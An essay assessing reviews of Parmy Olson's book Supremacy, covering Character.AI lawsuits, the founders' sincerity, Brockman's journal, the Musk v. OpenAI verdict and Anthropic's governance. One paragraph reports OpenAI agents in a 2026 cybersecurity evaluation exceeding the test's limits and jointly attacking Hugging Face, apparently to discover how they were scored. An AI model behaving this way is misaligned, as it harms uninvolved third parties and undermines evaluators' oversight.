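Huminski's complaint is a little unfair to the book, because Olson gives a prominent place to the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which addresses a version of his question. Bender and colleagues put that question in their subtitle, *Can Language Models Be Too Big?*, and stressed that the risks and benefits "do not accrue to the same people". But Olson described the paper more narrowly to Hendrix, as an early warning about unintended side effects. Her closing line about finding out the price also assumes that the decision to go ahead has already been made.

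### Character.AI and the Hugging Face attack

Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, launched Character.AI in 2021. Its users talk to chatbots that often imitate celebrities or fictional characters. Olson told Hendrix in November 2024 that she had interviewed teenagers who spent five to seven hours a day on the service. She thought the bots were so agreeable that their users might find it harder to relate to other people.

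By then Megan Garcia of Florida had sued the company over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families also sued, alleging that the service had given their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. In 2026 the company agreed to settle five of the cases, including Garcia's, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). It had also stopped users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its bots.

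Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive cited legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also reported significant revenue struggles, so the lawsuits were not the only cause. Although a settlement does not prove that the chatbots caused a death, the case supports Olson's view that harms from products already on sale deserve urgent attention. It also shows that Price described Olson's concerns too narrowly, since the danger she discussed with Hendrix was not racial or gender bias. Bender and colleagues had warned of a similar danger in 2021, when they wrote that people find meaning in machine-made text where there is none.

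Events at OpenAI in July 2026 support Price. During a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents built by the company attacked Hugging Face, an outside business that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated attack that lasted several days. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring them.

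The agents went outside the limits of a test and together attacked Hugging Face, a company that had no part in it. The attack was not a catastrophe, and it fell short of the "misanthropic AI" of Price's review. Olson could reasonably have called such behaviour speculative when she finished her book in March 2024. Since the attack, loss of control over AI systems has also belonged among present harms.

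## Whether the founders' ideals were sincere, and whether they mattered

Olson's claim that Hassabis and Altman gave up their ideals depends on their having held them, and she believes they did. She told Hendrix that both began with "almost utopian" goals and that she saw no Machiavellian intent in either. She thought the outcome was perhaps inevitable, and that they might have set up responsible oversight and stayed away from the large technology companies only "in a parallel universe."

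If sincere and cynical founders alike would inevitably have ended up depending on Google or Microsoft, then that dependence doesn't show whether these founders were sincere, and their sincerity has to be judged on other evidence.

Olson's portrait of Altman leaves room for doubt about his sincerity. She told Hendrix that he "knows how to give people what they want", and that he leans towards authority and controversy to "inoculate himself" against later challenges. After the release of ChatGPT, he toured world capitals and testified to the US Senate, and officials came away thinking he wanted them to regulate his company. Olson remarked that the head of a private company would normally want to avoid regulation.

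### Reviewers who trusted the founders less

Huminski, in Diplomatic Courier, calls the founders' ambitions "ostensibly noble (though wholly self-serving)". He wonders how much of them was ever real and how much was "a convenient fiction clung to with ideological zeal". He seems to suspect self-deception more than lying, since people who cling to a fiction with zeal usually believe it.

Fowlie found the book "overly trusting" of Altman and Hassabis and their stated ideals, which surprised him because Olson also discusses Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who presented himself as a devoted altruist until his exchange collapsed. Fowlie writes that Bankman-Fried indicated after his convictions that he had exaggerated his altruism, but the best-known admission came a year before the trial, in messages to a Vox journalist in November 2022. Bankman-Fried's case shows that a founder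 can profess altruism for years and deceive well-informed people, but it is not evidence that Altman or Hassabis did so.

Vincent complains that the two laboratories had "vague goals of helping humankind", and that their leaders worry about AI falling into anyone's hands but their own. He wrongly says that DeepMind began as a nonprofit, but the goals were vague. A founder who has promised only to benefit humanity can change almost anything about a company and still say he is keeping his promise.

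### The king of the cannibals

The novelist and critic John Lanchester reviewed *Supremacy* in the London Review of Books in late 2025, together with Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and two books about the chipmaker Nvidia. He found Olson "essentially positive about Altman", Keach Hagey's biography *The Optimist* more equivocal, and Hao's book much more sceptical.

Lanchester illustrates the difference with a remark by Paul Graham, Altman's mentor at Y Combinator. Graham said that you could parachute Altman onto an island full of cannibals and come back in five years to find him king. Hagey, as Lanchester seems to read her, presents this as a joke and essentially a compliment. In Hao's book it illustrates "an unprincipled ambition so intense it has a tinge of sociopathy". Olson is closer to Hagey. She told Hendrix that one reason for Altman's success was his talent for winning over people in authority,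 which he showed from his school days through his career, gaining mentors such as Graham.

Graham made the remark in a 2008 essay advising start-ups on how to raise money, and he meant to praise Altman's skill at making deals, which favours the lighter reading. But the remark is about Altman's ability, and someone who can win power anywhere may want it for good or bad purposes. Olson has also praised Hao's book, on Penguin's page for it, for exposing the "egos and uneasy compromises" behind OpenAI, so the two writers may disagree less than Lanchester's comparison suggests.

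Lanchester also doubts that Altman's warnings about human extinction are sincere. Altman "might have believed it, once upon a time", he writes, but such talk is also "a wonderful marketing tool", because a product that might kill everyone must be very powerful. He says OpenAI's publicity stunts included the 2019 announcement that its GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release without restrictions.

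Altman's early warnings about AI are hard to explain as marketing, because he was already calling it potentially the worst thing ever in 2014, when he had no AI product to sell. Marketing could explain why he kept giving them. Lanchester's better evidence comes from people who worked with Altman. Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei all attended the hotel meeting that led to OpenAI and later fell out with Altman. For each of them, Lanchester says, the issue was whether Altman believed what he had said about safety. All three went on to found competing companies, which gave them a commercial reason to criticize him. However, Sutskever and Amodei also gave up senior positions at the leading laboratory in their field, which they had little reason to do if they trusted its chief executive.

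### What the founders gave up

Anyone can make public statements, so a founder's sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity. The best evidence for Hassabis's sincerity is DeepMind's plan for an outside ethics board. DeepMind's leaders worked on the plan for years without the public knowing, so they are unlikely to have done it for show. A board of eminent outsiders would have restrained Hassabis as well as Google. But leaving Google would also have given DeepMind's managers more freedom, and Hassabis stayed when Google refused to let DeepMind leave.

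Olson also heard a story that suggests DeepMind's managers believed their own predictions. A former executive remembered some of them saying, in earnest, that in a few years they would not need to worry about raising money, because AGI would have abolished the economy. But someone can sincerely believe that AGI is coming and still have selfish plans for it.

Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. Forgoing equity was a real sacrifice, though he could afford it. Lanchester notes that he had owned 2 percent of the payments company Stripe, a stake that would have been worth about $2 billion in late 2025. Reports in 2024 that he planned to take OpenAI equity after all further weaken the evidence that his ideals were sincere.

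The founders' charitable gifts are not good evidence of sincerity either. Musk put in $38 million, but others appear to have given less than they promised. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI lawsuits, published details of a sworn deposition in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, admitted that he never gave the $100,000 he had promised in a fundraising email. He also did not believe that Altman had given the $10 million mentioned in the same email.

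### Brockman's journal

The most revealing private evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, in which he accused them of betraying a shared commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. His lawyers obtained a journal that Brockman kept in 2017, when the founders had realized that donations would not pay for AGI and were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. Fortune (2026) called the journal the most damaging single piece of evidence on whether the defendants had deceived Musk. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, quoted it when she sent the case to trial.

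In September 2017 Brockman wrote that this was the founders' only chance to "get out from Elon", and then asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He saw no conflict between wanting independence and wanting a fortune, and he thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

The entry for 6 November is harder to interpret. The founders were considering a "b-corp", a business with a stated public purpose. Brockman wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a b-corp three months later "then it was a lie". According to Fortune, he wrote this after he and Altman had given Musk that assurance, which OpenAI denies. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), the company printed longer extracts and argued that Brockman was worried about accepting terms he might later break, and that the founders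 never accepted them.

The wording of that line fits OpenAI's explanation better, since Brockman then drafts what the founders should tell Musk instead. But he also predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him", and wrote that converting to a b-corp without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Sixteen months later, OpenAI created its capped-profit company without Musk. OpenAI replies that by then Musk had left and had encouraged the others to find their own way of raising billions. OpenAI chose these extracts while defending itself in court, but they include passages that embarrass it.

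According to the same notes, Altman said in private that he cared most about "optimum output", and that if Brockman and Sutskever would be unhappy in a nonprofit, they should "figure out the b-corp". For Altman, then, the nonprofit form was a means to an end, and he was ready to drop it two years before Microsoft invested. This fits poorly with Olson's account, in which pressure from a large company gradually weakens the ideal.

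The founders' ideal of independence looks more sincere in the notes. Musk wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla, and the founders preferred even an ordinary nonprofit to that. Sutskever did not want to be "locked into" Tesla. They turned down a rich owner when they badly needed money. But they also had a selfish reason to refuse, because Musk, by OpenAI's account, demanded full control and a majority of the shares.

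Private remarks also give some support to the catastrophe-prevention ideal. On a call with Musk and Brockman in September 2017, Sutskever suggested that the new company's mission should be to minimize existential risk "by building friendly AGI". Musk, on the same call, wanted the company to be "essentially philanthropic", but he also said that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground", so he evidently cared how the change would look.

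Altman's private messages to Musk are less useful. A list of trial exhibits on techyes.pages.dev includes a 2015 email in which Altman discussed who should sit on the new laboratory's governance board and mentioned a "regulation letter", apparently a public call to regulate AI. The email matches what he said in public, but he was trying to recruit Musk at the time, and Musk now alleges that Altman copied his views to win his trust and money.

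### A verdict about dates

The three-week trial took place in Oakland in April and May 2026. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why Brockman had not given most of it to the nonprofit. Musk himself told the court that he had supported a for-profit entity and objected only to one that overshadowed the charity, so the dispute was about how far OpenAI had gone. OpenAI's side argued that Musk sued only once the company had become a serious competitor to his own AI business, xAI.

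A week before the verdict, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that neither side had produced a "smoking-gun document". The judge said the trial would depend on whom the jurors believed.

The nine jurors did not have to decide this, because on 18 May they found, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered no questions about the allegations themselves. Molo told the Daily Journal that he would have won on the charge that OpenAI broke its duties as a charity, but no court has ruled on that charge.

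Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. His antitrust claims were not part of the trial. On 1 July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate them and any other claims that had not reached final judgment. The appointment, reported in MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026), is the latest known step in the case.

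OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk's donations came without conditions, and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind in an expensive race. The second argument is close to Olson's. It sounds like criticism in her book, but it served as a defence in court because the founders can't be blamed much for changing course if the cost of AGI forced them to.

### Washington and China

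Whether cost forced the founders to yield depends partly on what governments might have done. Huminski observes that Washington "barely features" in *Supremacy*, and that Congress reacts to technology instead of guiding it. But he doubts that early intervention would have changed either laboratory's course, because governments face the same pressure to be first, from military rivals as well as markets.

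That may be too pessimistic. No regulator stopped Google from buying DeepMind in 2014. If one had, DeepMind would still have needed money, but might have raised it from several investors and kept its own board. Charity law, which isn't specific to AI, later helped keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control. Governments could also have paid for the computers, as they do for particle accelerators.

Olson qualified her own view similarly. By "inevitable" she meant inevitable in the present world, where, she told Hendrix, AI lacks proper oversight and politicians depend on technology companies. When Altman appeared before the Senate, one senator asked whether he would like to be the regulator himself. Olson hoped that breaking up Google might make the market more competitive, but in September 2025 a federal judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The outcome Olson calls inevitable is therefore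 partly a result of political choices, and her book would have been stronger if it had examined them.

In Dialogue Review, Cain raises a similar objection about China. Olson discusses the risk that strict European rules will give the United States and China an advantage, but Cain thinks she pays too little attention to how China and other non-Western countries approach AI, and so misses a chance to examine how different political and economic systems affect the technology.

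China would also have been a useful test of her thesis. Large technology companies such as Alibaba build leading models there too, which suggests that cost favours big companies under very different governments. But DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose founder paid for its early research, so for a time it needed neither a technology giant nor outside investors.

### Anthropic as a comparison

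Anthropic is a closer comparison, because its founders came from OpenAI and faced the same costs. Dario Amodei, who Lanchester writes had questioned Altman's commitment to safety, founded the company with several colleagues in 2021. They set it up as a public benefit corporation and later gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, power over its board. Anthropic says the trust can elect a majority of the directors and that its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

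Anthropic still needed a lot of money. Amazon and Google invested billions and supplied computing power, and in September 2025 a group of investors put in another $13 billion.

The comparison counts against the strong form of Olson's claim, because founders who wanted AGI did not have to hand control to a single technology company, and decisions about legal structure made a difference. It supports the weaker claim that these founders need commercial money. Anthropic's founders had seen what happened at OpenAI and planned for it, yet they too turned to large companies and other investors.

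It is harder to say whether the trust protects the public. OpenAI's nonprofit board also had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but when it used that power in 2023, the dismissal did not last. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's trustees could win a similar fight with employees and shareholders who stood to lose billions. Anthropic says a large enough majority of its stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The public therefore relies partly on the good intentions of the founders and the other shareholders.

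The intentions of Anthropic's founders are as hard to verify as Altman's. All of them have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which would be an enormous sacrifice if they carry it out. Anthropic's success also does not prove that DeepMind could have stayed independent. Anthropic is only one company, and it started when investors already took AGI seriously, which few did when Hassabis was looking for money in 2010.
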